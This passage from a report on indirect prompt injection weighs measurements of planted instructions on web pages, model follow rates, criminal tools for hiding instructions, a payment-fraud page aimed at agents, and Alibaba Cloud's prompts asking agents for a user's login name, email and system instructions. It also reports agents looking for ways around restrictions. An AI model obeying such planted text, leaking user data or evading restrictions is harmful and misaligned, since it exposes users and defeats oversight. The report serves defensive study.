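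About 87% of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor, so hidden text is not by itself a sign of criminal intent. The instructions also tended to stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages found in an archive from a year earlier, about 66% already contained instructions at that time.

The team also tested whether models would follow the planted instructions it had found. It took 100 different instructions, presented each page in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise it. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed-source models in 0.6%. Among the four formats, plain text had the highest rate, at 3.9%, probably because the conversion removed signs that the instructions had been hidden.

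Errors help explain some of the low rates. When models received the full, unprocessed response from a website, they followed planted instructions in only 0.2% of runs, but 25.8% of runs ended in errors because many responses were too long. In six runs, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These tests measured whether a model changed its summary, not whether a complete agent stole or deleted anything. They also used text already on the web, most of it crude. A skilled attacker targeting a particular agent would probably do better. The search missed unfamiliar wording, other languages, pages behind a login, and sites that show instructions only to AI agents. The counts are therefore a minimum for public pages and are weak evidence about attacks sent by email.

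Some criminals are trying to use AI agents to commit payment fraud. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete details of a PayPal payment and instructions for an AI agent to make it. The discovery does not establish that any agent paid.

### Rising detections and tools for sale

A widely quoted figure for the growth in attacks during the spring of 2026 comes from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). The security company's detections of longer malicious texts in the prompts it observed rose roughly fivefold between March and May, when they approached 1% of those prompts. The share in March would therefore have been about 0.2%.

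Check Point interprets this as a rise in indirect prompt injection, because long malicious texts are more typical of web pages and documents than of what people type into a chatbot. This is plausible, but length alone does not show where a text came from. Detections can also rise because a company improves its detector, gains different customers or sees more security testing. A detected attack may have failed, so the figure does not measure successful attacks or harm.

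Check Point's 1% is a share of the prompts the security company observed, and the 8 pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found is a share of public web pages, so the two figures do not conflict. Neither measures the probability that an attacker will take over a given agent.

Criminals have also begun selling tools for these attacks. In July 2026 Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools sold by subscription on closed forums, starting at about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The calendar tool uses much the same entry point as the 2025 attacks on Gemini. Other sellers planned to put instructions in online advertisements, which would appear on pages the attacker did not control.

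The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and doubted that an agent would read the instructions in one of the sample PDFs, because of where the tool had placed them. It had not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. It speculated that they had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still worked well. It did cite one real case, found by Unit 42, in which a scam page included instructions meant to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement.

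Reports of these tools were still circulating in November. Underhill (2026) repeated the $150 price in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* and noted that Proofpoint had not established that the tools were widely used.

| Source | What it counted | What it found | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Malicious instructions on archived web pages | 32% rise from November to February | Attempts |
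| Khodayari and colleagues | Instructions matching known phrases | 15,387, of which 13 sought data | Attempts |
| The same researchers' test | Summaries changed by planted text | 81 of 5,200 runs | Success in a laboratory |
| Check Point Research | Longer malicious texts in observed prompts | Roughly fivefold rise from March to May | Detected attempts |
| Proofpoint | Advertisements on criminal forums | Tools from about $150 a month | Preparation |

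None of these figures counts successful attacks on agents in use. The best-documented harm came through routes other than prompt injection, such as Drift's stolen tokens, the malicious Nx release, fake skills and malicious routers. This may be partly because prompt injection is harder for investigators to see. A stolen token leaves a record when someone uses it from an unfamiliar address, whereas an agent misled by an email may send data out through an account it normally uses. Published cases could therefore undercount successful prompt injections, but there is no good estimate of how many are missing.

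### Alibaba Cloud's questions for agents

In December 2026 a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX found instructions to AI agents in responses from Alibaba Cloud. The developer had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool for managing cloud services. After about an hour of normal use, requests to several services began to fail.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of the error responses contained a long English text addressed to the agent. In it, the agent was asked for the computer's login name, the developer's email address and the location of the project's code. The agent was also asked which agent and model were running, what its task was, and what instructions and tools it was using. Alibaba Cloud needed none of this information to answer the requests.

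The developer checked whether someone else had inserted the text. A separate program repeated the requests and confirmed that the server's security certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own address. The developer's Mac had no additional certificate that would have let another program alter the traffic. The text also came back when the developer used different software, but only if the request carried the official tool's exact identifying label. With a slightly different label, the service returned an ordinary error.

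These checks pointed to Alibaba Cloud rather than a malicious router or a tampered copy of the tool. They came from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but the company confirmed on 2 December that it had sent such text. It said that frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered a security measure meant to tell suspected abuse from normal use. It also said it would use any information it gathered for security only.

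That explanation does not fully match what the developer reported, because a single request with the right label brought the text back. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the developer's account or connection as suspicious, but this is not settled. Alibaba Cloud said it would in future use countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of abuse and would no longer send them as prompts.

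The developer did not supply any of the information or contact the address given in the text. The attempt is confirmed, but according to The Hacker News, there is no evidence that any agent complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

Many websites plant instructions to identify AI bots, and Alibaba Cloud said its text had a similar purpose. But its text went to an agent on a developer's own computer, where the agent might have been able to read the files and settings needed to answer. Customers who trust a cloud provider with the data they store there have not necessarily agreed to give it details of their laptops and other work. A client that treated any response from an official service as safe to follow would have offered no protection, because the valid certificate proved where the text came from but gave the agent no reason to obey it.

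### Unintended actions without an attacker

Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is trying to mislead them. An agent may misunderstand an ambiguous request, or look for a way around a restriction when it should stop. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made both kinds of mistake, and GPT-6 Astra made far fewer. The ambiguous requests came in simulated workplaces, but on a real website the same error could affect people with no connection to the agent's user.

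Defences against prompt injection do not address this problem, because the agent is not following a stranger's instructions. Fixed limits on what the agent can reach still help, because they apply regardless of why the agent acts.
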